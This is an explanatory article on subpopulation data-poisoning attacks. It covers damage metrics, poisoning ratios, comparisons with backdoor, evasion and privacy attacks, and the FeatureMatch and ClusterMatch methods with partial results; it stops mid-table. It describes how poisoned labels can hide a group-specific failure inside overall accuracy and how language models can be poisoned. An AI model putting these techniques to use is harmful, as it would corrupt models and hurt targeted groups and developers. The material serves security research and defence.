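# Subpopulation Poisoning Attacks and the Complexity of Machine Learning Models

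## Poisoned training data, subpopulations and model capacity

In a subpopulation poisoning attack, an attacker inserts wrong examples into a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes on one kind of input, such as records of people in one age group, while handling everything else about as well as it otherwise would. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced and formally defined the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fragile Giants* that models with more parameters were more vulnerable to it, which is a concern because models keep growing. Other researchers attribute vulnerability mainly to the data and to where the attacked group lies within it.

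### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. A typical task is to predict from a person's demographic details whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Researchers often use UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,843 records, to test classifiers on this task. Instead of writing the rule by hand, developers supply a training set of n pairs (x, y), where x holds one person's details and y is the correct answer, and a training program searches for a rule that fits the pairs.

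The rule takes the form of a model with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which usually start at random values. For each example the model outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the recorded label into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training program takes a random batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes the change:

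$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\text{batch})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ℓ for the loss, ∇ for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this step over many batches. The developers then try the model on test data, which are records not used in training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy.

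The training procedure does not check whether a label is true. If a record wrongly puts a surgeon's income below $50,000, the loss penalises the model for predicting a higher income. The penalty is largest when the model is most confident of the right answer, because it then gives the recorded label the lowest probability.

### Training data that nobody has fully checked

Data poisoning means adding or modifying training samples to alter how the trained model behaves. Both methods are described in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). If D is the clean training set and D<sub>p</sub> is the attacker's additions, the training program minimises the loss over both together and cannot distinguish them. The simplest kind of poisoning is label flipping, which gives a wrong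 label to an ordinary input, such as a realistic photograph, review or record of a person.

Large training sets are open to poisoning because developers collect them from too many sources to vet. Jagielski and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI trained its 2019 language model, GPT-2, on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and Google trained word-prediction models on data from Android phones. An attacker with a few Reddit accounts or a few phones could have added chosen material to either dataset. Vassilev and colleagues note that usually no single organisation controls all the training data for more recent large general-purpose models. Many data repositories are lists of labels and links to images or texts stored on other people's servers. Gupta and colleagues point out that contributors sometimes conceal or encrypt their data to protect privacy, which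 can also make inspection impossible.

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to mount in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, and the cases they list all involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal would misclassify that family. The VirusTotal case comes closest to a subpopulation attack because the attacker wanted the system to fail on one kind of file.

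### Subpopulations and capacity

A subpopulation, or group for short, is a subset of the data whose members resemble each other, such as the reviews of vegan restaurants in a collection of restaurant reviews. Jagielski and colleagues define it as the set of possible inputs that lie close together under some measure of distance. The measure can be all-or-nothing. For example, two people are at distance 0 if they share an age band and a sex, and at distance 1 otherwise. Annotations like these produce groups that a person would recognise. The measure can also be numerical, in which case a clustering program sorts the inputs into groups that may have no everyday name. Both methods give the attacker a filter function F, which returns 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others.

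A model's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. Suppose someone has to separate vineyards from pasture on a map with one straight line, and a small patch of vines lies deep in the pasture. The line must either leave the patch on the wrong side or take a good deal of pasture with it. A freehand line can loop around the patch, much as a model with more capacity can fit a more complex pattern. The argument that larger models are more vulnerable to subpopulation poisoning starts from this idea. The poisoned group is like the patch of vines, and a flexible model can learn the wrong label for it without changing its predictions for the data around it.

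Researchers usually approximate a model's capacity by its number of trainable parameters. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on 7,000 photographs of faces to distinguish men from women. In one version they trained only the last layer, which has about 8,000 parameters, and in the other they trained every layer, about 134 million parameters in total. The first version had roughly one trainable parameter per photograph, and the second about 19,000. The count is only a proxy for capacity, because both versions pass a photograph through a network of the same size. The first version leaves the earlier layers as previous training on a large image collection had set them.

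An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which neural networks memorised randomly selected datasets.

Memorisation means predicting an example correctly only because that example was in the training data. A pupil who answers "408" to 17 × 24 only because the sum was on last week's worksheet has memorised it, and won't be able to work out 17 × 25. Memorisation can be useful because some examples are so rare that a model has little else to go on. But it isn't enough for the attack, since a model that memorised each poisoned record and learned nothing more from it would still treat new members of the group correctly. For the attack to work, the model has to extend the wrong label from the poisoned records to the rest of their group, but not beyond it.

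### Robustness and the two kinds of damage

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", wording it takes from an international standard. With poisoning, the circumstance that varies is the training data. A learning method is robust if tampering with a small number of training records barely changes the resulting model's accuracy on any group.

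Trustworthiness is broader. NIST breaks it into seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, with harmful bias under control. Robustness belongs to the first of these and data poisoning to security. A subpopulation attack touches both, and it touches fairness too if the group is a demographic one. (NIST's site stated in July 2026 that a revision of the framework was in progress.)

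To put a number on the loss of performance, Jagielski and colleagues compare two models. Write f for the model that a learning method produces from the clean training set D, and g for the model that the same method produces from D and the poison D<sub>p</sub> together. Target damage is

$$\text{Target damage} = \Pr[\,g(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\,] - \Pr[\,f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1\,]$$

and collateral damage is

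$$\text{Collateral damage} = \Pr[\,g(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0\,] - \Pr[\,f(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 0\,]$$

Pr is the probability of an error on a randomly drawn input x with true label y. In each formula, the first term is the poisoned model's error rate and the second is the clean model's. The condition after the bar restricts the draw to the group (F = 1) or to everything else (F = 0). Target damage is therefore how much poisoning raises the error rate on the group, which Gupta and colleagues write as the equivalent fall in accuracy. If accuracy on the group drops from 90% to 30%, target damage is 0.6. The attacker wants high target damage, collateral damage near zero, and as few poisoned records as possible.

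Researchers estimate both quantities on test data that neither the model nor the attacker has seen, to find out whether the wrong label has spread to new members of the group. Two properties of target damage matter when comparing groups. It cannot exceed the clean model's accuracy on a group, so its maximum is lower for groups on which that model was already poor. It is also less precise for small groups, since with ten test records in a group, one changed prediction moves the result by ten percentage points.

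### How average accuracy hides the attack

Overall accuracy is an average over all test records, so each group affects it only in proportion to its size. If the group makes up a share p of the test data, then

overall fall = p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 records, 100 of which (1%) belong to the attacked group, and the clean model is 90% accurate both inside and outside the group. The attack cuts accuracy on the group from 90% to 30%, adding 60 errors, and leaves accuracy on the other records unchanged. The total number of correct answers falls from 9,000 to 8,940, so overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points, to 89.4%.

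A developer would probably not notice even the 0.6-point drop in accuracy. Both damage formulas compare the poisoned model with one trained without the poison, and only a researcher who ran the attack has both. The developer has a single model with 89.4% accuracy and no sign that 90.0% was possible. An attack on the model's overall performance is easier to spot because it drags down the standard metrics.

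Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal the damage if someone picked the right group. NIST says accuracy measurements "may include" such a breakdown. But the number of possible groups grows quickly. Gupta and colleagues define groups by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so m attributes give 2<sup>m</sup> separate groups. With ten attributes there are 1,024 groups, and a test set of 10,000 records has fewer than ten per group on average, which makes a real collapse in accuracy hard to distinguish from chance.

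### The poisoning ratio

Researchers measure the strength of an attack relative to the subpopulation, not the whole dataset. The poisoning ratio, α, is the number of poisoned training points in the subpopulation divided by the number of clean ones. Both research teams use α for this ratio, but they obtain it in different ways, and their numbers of poisoned records differ considerably.

Jagielski and colleagues add new mislabelled records to the training set and leave the original ones untouched, while Gupta and colleagues flip the labels of existing records. In both cases, α is the ratio of mislabelled to clean records in the targeted group. For a group of m records, Jagielski and colleagues add αm records, and Gupta and colleagues flip αm/(1 + α). If m = 300 and α = 2, the first method produces 600 mislabelled records alongside 300 clean ones, while the second produces 200 mislabelled records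 and 100 clean ones, keeping the total at 300.

| α | Records added | Clean records beside them | Records flipped in place | Clean records left | Mislabelled share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |

At α = 1, the group has as many wrong labels as right ones, and above that most of its labels are wrong. An attacker who adds records always needs 1 + α times as many poisoned records as one who flips the labels of existing records. At α = 2, with a training set of 30,000 records, the poisoned records make up about 2% of the final data if the attacker adds records and 0.7% if the attacker flips labels.

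The two methods also assume different attackers. An attacker who adds records only has to leave them where the developer will collect them, and in the setting of Jagielski and colleagues never sees the real training set. One who flips labels in place has to reach records the developer already holds, or take part in labelling them. After an addition, the model still trains on all 300 correct records, but the group carries three times its former weight in the loss. Flipping leaves the group's weight unchanged but removes two thirds of its correct labels. An equal α therefore guarantees only an equal share of wrong labels within the group, so the two teams' damage figures at α = 2 are not directly comparable.

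## Why complexity raises concern, and how this attack compares with others

Many reasons for distrusting large models apply whether or not anyone poisons them. A larger model usually trains on more data than anyone can check, and it can retain more rare examples. It is also harder to inspect, and its good average performance may hide failures on small groups. Subpopulation poisoning is one of several kinds of attack on machine-learning models. Model size does not affect all of those attacks in the same way, and it may help against some.

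### Reasons to distrust larger models

Larger models need more training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a language model with 520 billion parameters makes the best use of its computing budget when it trains on about 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At that ratio, roughly 21 tokens per parameter, a model twice the size would need twice as much text. If a token is about three quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 60,000 years to read the training set.

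Developers collect text on this scale from the web, where a page can change after one person lists it and before another downloads it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on a published list of training pages and replace their content. Few developers of the largest models publish key details of their data sources, so outsiders can't check them. A small model trained on the same text would take in the same poison, so size raises concern here only indirectly, because large models need so much text.

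A second concern is that a model that memorises rare cases can also memorise false labels among them. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman showing that a learner sometimes has to memorise training labels to come close to the best achievable accuracy. A developer who suppressed memorisation altogether would therefore lose some accuracy, mostly on unusual cases.

Large models are also hard to inspect. A person can read a short decision rule and notice that it treats one age group oddly, but nobody can do this with a list of 134 million numbers. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that reviewers can often find a vulnerability in open-source software by reading the code, but may not be able to find one encoded in a model's weights. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model's output stays within limits for a whole range of inputs, began with small networks.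 Researchers have since extended it to larger ones, but it requires a lot of computation and still scales poorly.

Finally, developers often choose between models by their overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less fair and less robust to attack. Optimising for robustness can in turn lower accuracy and make outcomes less fair. Experiments are needed to test whether greater capacity lets a model fail on only one group. If it does, overall accuracy will become less informative as models grow.

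### Attacks by stage and by what the attacker needs

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls, and knows. Attacks on a finished model include evasion and privacy attacks. Poisoning happens during training.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives it the wrong label. Often the alteration is so small that a person wouldn't notice it. One simple method, the fast gradient sign method, reuses the mathematics of training. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it:

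$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\ell(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and ε limits how much each number in the input can change. For a photograph, the formula slightly raises or lowers every pixel value, whichever increases the loss. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, but attackers who can only send queries can use other methods, which Vassilev and colleagues say typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

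Evasion is better documented outside the laboratory than poisoning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or using deepfakes. Real attackers often don't use mathematical methods. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

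Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing its predictions. The attacker may want to learn whether one person's record was in the training data (membership inference), recover the content of records (reconstruction), or learn what share of the records has some attribute (property inference). Other attackers try to copy the model.

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in which inputs they affect. An availability attack is meant to make the whole model useless. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on "spam" emails filled with words common in legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate messages. Attacks like this often require poisoning a large share of the training data.

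A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few inputs chosen in advance. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several copies or near-copies of the chosen input with the wrong label. Researchers therefore mostly study the harder clean-label version, in which the attacker subtly alters the content of the poisoned examples and every example has a correct label.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger. The first such attack on modern image classifiers, BadNets in 2017, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time.

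A subpopulation attack also begins with poisoned training data, but it needs no trigger. It affects ordinary inputs from the targeted group, including those from people who had no contact with the attacker.

| Attack | Must the attacker tamper with training data? | Must the attacker alter test inputs? | Effect on unseen inputs | Visible in overall accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | Yes | Errors only on inputs that the attacker alters | No, if the test data are unaltered |
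| Privacy attack | Usually not | No, but most need to query the model | No errors; information leaks | No |
| Availability poisoning | Yes | No | Errors on inputs of every kind | Yes, clearly |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | Little beyond the chosen inputs | Hardly at all |
| Backdoor | Usually | Yes, to insert the trigger | Errors on any input with the trigger | No, unless test inputs contain the trigger |
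| Subpopulation poisoning | Yes | No | Errors on new members of the group | Only in proportion to the group's size |

The boundaries between types of attack are less firm than they look in a table. Two research teams cited by Vassilev and colleagues used poisoning to improve a privacy attack. They corrupted the records that had a certain attribute, which helped them infer how common the attribute was. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering the training code instead of the data.

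Jagielski and colleagues compared their attack with four related ones and concluded that only theirs worked on images, text and tables, needed no access to the exact training set, did not alter test inputs and extended to unseen cases. The inventors of an attack naturally choose criteria that it meets, but Vassilev and colleagues independently observe that researchers had tested the earlier targeted attacks only on images, with one exception that required control of a large fraction of the training set. Another of the comparisons is now dated. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues wrote that backdoor attackers needed a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were citing evidence that a relatively small portion can be enough to poison language models.

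### Between one input and all of them

Jagielski and colleagues describe the subpopulation attack as an interpolation between targeted and availability attacks. These are the two extreme cases of the filter function F, which picks out the group. If F returns 1 for a single photograph and 0 for everything else, the attack is targeted. Target damage then depends only on whether poisoning makes the model misclassify that photograph, and collateral damage covers all other inputs. If F returns 1 for every input, the attack is an availability attack. Target damage is then the fall in overall accuracy, and there can be no collateral damage because no inputs lie outside the group.

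Most groups lie between these extremes, and attacks on larger groups are more visible. Without collateral damage, a target damage of 0.6 lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points if the group makes up 1% of the data, 6 points if it makes up 10%, and 60 points if it makes up all of it.

The number of poisoned records grows in the same way. At a poisoning ratio of 1, the attacker adds one poisoned record for each clean record in the targeted group, so attacking 1% of the training data enlarges the set by 1% and attacking everyone doubles it. Attacking a moderately small group therefore affects more victims than a targeted attack does, with fewer poisoned records and less risk of discovery than an availability attack.

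This proportional rule does not hold for very small groups. Jagielski and colleagues note that targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch needed around 50 poisoned points to change one prediction, which is a poisoning ratio of 50 if that one input counts as a group. The number is high partly because those attackers had to keep the labels correct. It may also be high because a single photograph has correctly labelled neighbours in the training data, which make the model more likely to give the right answer.

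If neighbours matter, similar inputs should be easier to attack together than inputs scattered across the data. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. They used an existing clean-label attack, Witches' Brew, with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set) to make a model misclassify 30 chosen pictures. The attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the pictures when they were picked at random from one class, and 13.4% when they came from a single cluster of similar pictures within a class. The success rate nearly doubled, but the model still classified most of the clustered pictures correctly.

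Backdoors don't fit on this line, because no filter on ordinary inputs can describe them. In the scheme of Jagielski and colleagues, a backdoor attack aims to harm the model's performance on the whole population of inputs once the trigger is added, and to preserve it on the same population without the trigger. The distinction can be less clear when the trigger is an everyday object, such as the sunglasses and earrings used in a facial-recognition attack that Vassilev and colleagues mention. An attacker who puts on sunglasses to be misidentified is using a backdoor, but the same poisoned model may also fail on the subpopulation of people who wear sunglasses anyway.

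### Where the NIST taxonomy puts it

In the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues discuss subpopulation poisoning under targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), a kind of integrity violation, rather than giving it its own category. An integrity violation makes a system produce wrong outputs that serve the attacker, while an availability breakdown stops people from getting reliable service at all. The classification fits the attacker's aim, since the model still works for most people.

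Subpopulation poisoning fits the definition of targeted poisoning less well. Vassilev and colleagues define targeted poisoning as changing a model's prediction "on a small number of targeted samples", whereas a subpopulation can include any number of inputs, most of which don't exist yet at the time of the attack. They acknowledge the difference by describing the subpopulation attack separately and adding that it generalises to all samples in the group. "All" is too strong, because in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments some groups were hard to attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisoned records as clean ones.

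That discussion is in the taxonomy's part on predictive AI, which covers systems that output a label or a number. The part on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text or images, also lists targeted poisoning. One example is a language model that writes bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain word or phrase. This could be a backdoor or a subpopulation attack, depending on who writes the phrase.

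*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines terms that separate the two cases. It describes an attack partly by its trigger function, which turns an ordinary input into one that activates the poison. If the function leaves the input unchanged, the review calls it an identity trigger. The review also describes the poison set, which is the data the attacker selects, either by keyword, such as all texts that contain a particular name, or by concept, such as all texts about political issues.

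A subpopulation attack on a language model would combine an identity trigger with a poison set defined by a name or a topic. Fendley and colleagues warn that researchers use the same terms differently. "Stealthiness", for example, can mean that poisoned texts are hard to detect or that the attacker needs only a few of them. A subpopulation attack might be stealthy in the second sense and still leave obviously mislabelled reviews that anyone inspecting the data would notice.

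### Poisoning and fairness constraints

A subpopulation attack on a demographic group makes a model less fair, so it is easy to confuse with attacks designed around fairness. Some developers train classifiers under a fairness constraint, which requires some measure of performance to be equal across groups. Under equalised odds, a common constraint, the income-prediction model would have to be as accurate for women as for men among people who earn more than $50,000, and also among those who earn less.

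In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker who controlled the selection or labelling of some training data could reduce test accuracy significantly more on classifiers with this fairness constraint than on classifiers without it. They attribute this to the constraint giving equal importance to groups of different sizes. If poisoned labels make a small group hard to predict, the training program can restore equality by predicting the large group less well, so a few poisoned records can reduce accuracy for both groups.

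That is almost the reverse of a subpopulation attack, because the constraint turns local damage into general damage.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by Solans, Biggio and Castillo, uses gradients to design poisoned points that widen the gap between a classifier's treatment of two groups. Jagielski and colleagues describe both this work and that of Chang and colleagues as attacks on models designed to satisfy fairness restrictions, but the description fits Chang and colleagues better, because Solans, Biggio and Castillo attacked ordinary classifiers. Their attack is closer to subpopulation poisoning, since both can leave one group worse off. However, Solans, Biggio and Castillo wanted a disparity between groups, which an attacker could also increase by favouring one of them. A subpopulation attacker wants errors on the chosen group, which may be a cluster of similar photographs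 with no connection to any demographic category.

### Privacy leakage and model size

Membership inference shows how memorisation can leak private information. Training lowers a model's loss on the training records, often below its loss on similar new ones. In the simplest version of the attack, described by Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker calculates the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for one patient's record (a loss of about 0.01) and 0.7 for the records of comparable patients (a loss of about 0.36). The first patient was probably in the training data. If the data came from a study of a rare disease, the attacker has learned the patient's diagnosis.

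The attack depends on the gap between the two losses. These would be similar for a model with too little capacity to fit individual records, while an overparameterised model can fit each training record closely. It is therefore reasonable to expect leakage to grow with model size.

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) measured this for text in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose models have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the same public dataset. They gave each model the opening of a passage from that dataset and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points. The models were also more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training data.

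To check whether larger models are simply better at guessing how a sentence continues, even without having seen it, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. Its largest version completed about 6% of the passages correctly, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed about 40%. Good guessing therefore explains only a small part of the result. These percentages don't describe the whole dataset, because the sample deliberately included many passages that appear repeatedly in the training data.

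Later work suggests that the amount of training data per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could reproduce them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. When the researchers trained models on ordinary text, memorisation grew until the models were full. With more data, the models memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

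A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, may therefore reveal no more about a typical passage than the smaller one. Morris and colleagues estimated that most modern language models train on too much data for loss-based membership inference to work reliably on an average example. The GPT-Neo comparison held the dataset fixed while the models grew, and size should matter most under that condition.

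Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised passages with rare words more than others, so people with unusual data may be exposed even when the typical record is safe. Averages can also hide the effect of poisoning on a small group, because the group's records are a small part of the data.

Protecting individual records doesn't necessarily protect facts about a group. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker learns from a model, usually by adding noise during training. Vassilev and colleagues say that it guards against membership inference, but they cite two results in which it did not protect against property inference. An attacker can still learn how common an attribute is, because that information is spread over many records. Subpopulation poisoning also relies on the combined effect of many records.

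### Evasion and model size

With evasion, theory gives a reason to want more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and x'. If L is small, a slight change to an input can change the output only slightly, and an evasion attack has little to work with. If L is large, there are places where a tiny change can have a big effect.

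Their theorem concerns n training examples, each described by d numbers, and a model with p parameters. Suppose that the labels contain some random noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, or d times as many. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Jagielski and colleagues trained on 25,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so n is 25,000, d is 3,072 and nd is about 77 million. For a model with 100,000 parameters, the right-hand side of the formula is about 28. It falls to 1 at about 77 million parameters, where a smooth fit becomes possible.

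These figures only illustrate the formula, because the pixels of real photographs depend on one another, which makes the effective value of d smaller. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of inputs satisfies isoperimetry, which holds for idealised distributions such as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere. Most importantly, the theorem gives only a minimum: a model below it can't fit noisy data smoothly, but a model above it may still have many abrupt changes, because ordinary training doesn't optimise for the smoothest fit.

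Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models of many sizes and found that larger ones were not consistently harder to fool unless they had received explicit safety training. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks and train the model to respond to them correctly. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to improve, although each one took more computation. Attackers also benefited from extra computation, and in these experiments they gained faster than defenders did.

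In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the results of adversarial training on images. Their best model classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The curves predicted that accuracy under such attacks would rise slowly with larger models and more data, then level off near 90%. People may not do much better, since some altered images no longer look like the original object to them either.

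The complexity of the attacker's own model can also matter. An attacker without access to the target model often trains a substitute, designs the attack on that, and hopes it transfers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding by Demontis and colleagues that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the substitute is, for both evasion and poisoning attacks.

A larger model trained on the same amount of data has a higher risk of privacy leaks, but its size can help against evasion attacks when developers use it well. Neither result establishes how size affects subpopulation poisoning. Smoothness, which protects a model from small changes to its inputs, could help the poisoner. If a model fits a wrong label smoothly, it also gives that label to nearby inputs, which in a subpopulation attack are the other members of the targeted group.

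## How the attack is carried out and what the first experiments found

An attacker who wants a model to mislabel one group without affecting its predictions for others must choose which group to target and which poisoned records to add. Jagielski and colleagues separated these choices in their framework, so an attacker can change the method for one and keep the other. They tested the framework on tabular data, photographs and film reviews, mostly with the simplest kind of poison, an ordinary record with a wrong label.

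### What the attacker knows

The attacker can add records to the training data but cannot change or remove existing ones, and cannot alter the inputs the trained model will receive. The attacker also cannot see the training set or the model's parameters, but has an auxiliary dataset, D<sub>aux</sub>, of different records from the same distribution, which might be a public collection of similar photographs or reviews. The attacker knows the loss function and has enough computing power to train a model comparable to the victim's. In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows the model's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers.

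Jagielski and colleagues describe this as a black-box setting, in which the attacker knows almost nothing about the learning algorithm's internals. Severi and Oprea (2021) call it "gray-box" in *Poisoning attacks*, lecture notes that cover their joint work. "Gray-box" fits better, because the more damaging way of choosing a group usually relies on the architecture.

The auxiliary data help the attacker more than it may seem. In the experiments, the attacker and the developer each had 7,000 face photographs in one case and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in another. An attacker with a smaller or less similar collection would probably do less damage. Severi and Oprea suggest that a powerful generative model could in theory supply the records instead, but it would have to be trained on data from the same distribution.

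### Choosing a group by annotation or by clustering

With FeatureMatch, the attacker picks a group by its annotations, and the filter function F returns 1 only for records that match the chosen values. On UCI Adult, the researchers formed groups from combinations of education level, race and gender. On UTKFace, where VGG-16 classified face photographs as men or women, they combined race with four age bands.

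ClusterMatch looks for groups that a neural network already handles alike. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, known as that layer's representation of the input. Photographs of a red car and a white car differ in many pixels, but their representations in a late layer may be similar, because colour is little help in recognising a car. The attacker proceeds in four steps:

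1. Train a substitute model on the auxiliary dataset.
2. Feed each auxiliary record to the substitute and save the representation from one layer.
3. Shorten the representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which they vary most.
4. Sort the shortened representations with k-means. This program starts with k provisional centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the clusters settle.

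A new input belongs to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its shortened representation, so F also works on records the attacker has never seen. For tabular data, the attacker can cluster the records directly, without a substitute model, as Jagielski and colleagues did in a 2019 workshop version of the work.

The researchers tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters and found little difference in the damage. Using too few clusters makes each one so large that an attack on it might show up in overall accuracy, while using too many means an attack affects hardly anyone. At 400, some clusters had no members in the test set, so the researchers settled on 100.

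An attacker who uses clustering gives up some control over who is affected, so an attacker targeting a particular age group needs FeatureMatch. But an attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread street signs, an example from Jagielski and colleagues, may not care which signs it misreads and can use clustering to find the most vulnerable ones.

### Label flipping, and why the errors can stay inside the group

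Label flipping is simple once the attacker has a filter function F. For a group with m clean training records, the attacker draws αm records from D<sub>aux</sub> for which F returns 1, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. If there are more than two labels, the attacker uses the wrong label with the highest loss, which is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The inputs are real records, so only their labels could reveal the poisoning.

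A simplified case shows how much poison this should take. Suppose that all m clean records have the correct label, and that the model can give the whole group a single probability q for the wrong label without affecting any other prediction. The group's contribution to the training loss is then

$$-m\ln(1-q) - \alpha m\ln q$$

The first term penalises the model for assigning low probability to the labels of the clean records, and the second does the same for the poisoned records. The sum is smallest when q = α/(1 + α), the mislabelled share of the group, so the prediction for the whole group flips when α exceeds 1. The formula includes no records outside the group, so there is no collateral damage.

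Real models only approximate this. All records share the same parameters, so a change made for one group can affect others. Members of a group also differ. Some are already close to being misclassified and may change label at α = 0.5, while others keep the correct label at α = 2.

How far a model can treat a group separately from the rest of the data depends on where the group lies. In the 2019 version, Jagielski and colleagues drew two groups for a linear classifier, which divides its inputs with a straight line. The classifier could get all of one group wrong without changing any other prediction, but it could not do the same with the second group without changing its predictions for a significant fraction of the data.

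Severi and Oprea give a similar example with three clusters of points, colored orange, blue and green. A linear classifier trained on clean data puts orange and blue on one side of its line and green on the other. The attacker then adds points from the orange region and labels them green. The retrained classifier puts most of the orange cluster on the green side.

For photographs, an attacker can also adjust the pixels of the poisoned images to increase the damage. On ten UTKFace groups at α = 1, the most effective method raised average target damage on a small model from 8.4% to 38.6%. That method was too slow to use on a large model, and a faster one lowered the damage there from 23.5% to 18.2%.

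### Results on small models

The researchers split each dataset into non-overlapping training, auxiliary and test sets, and averaged every result over three trials. They then ranked the groups by target damage and reported the worst one, five and ten.

For UCI Adult, they used a network with one hidden layer of ten units. With the 57 inputs of the 2019 version, such a network has about 600 parameters. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image-recognition network from scratch, and for UTKFace, they trained only the last layer of VGG-16. The fourth dataset, IMDB, contains 50,000 film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. For this task, they used the language model BERT, training only the last of its 12 blocks and a classifier on top.

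| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Worst group, α = 0.5 | Worst group, α = 1 | Worst group, α = 2 | Average of worst five, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | FeatureMatch | 83.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| UCI Adult | ClusterMatch | 83.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
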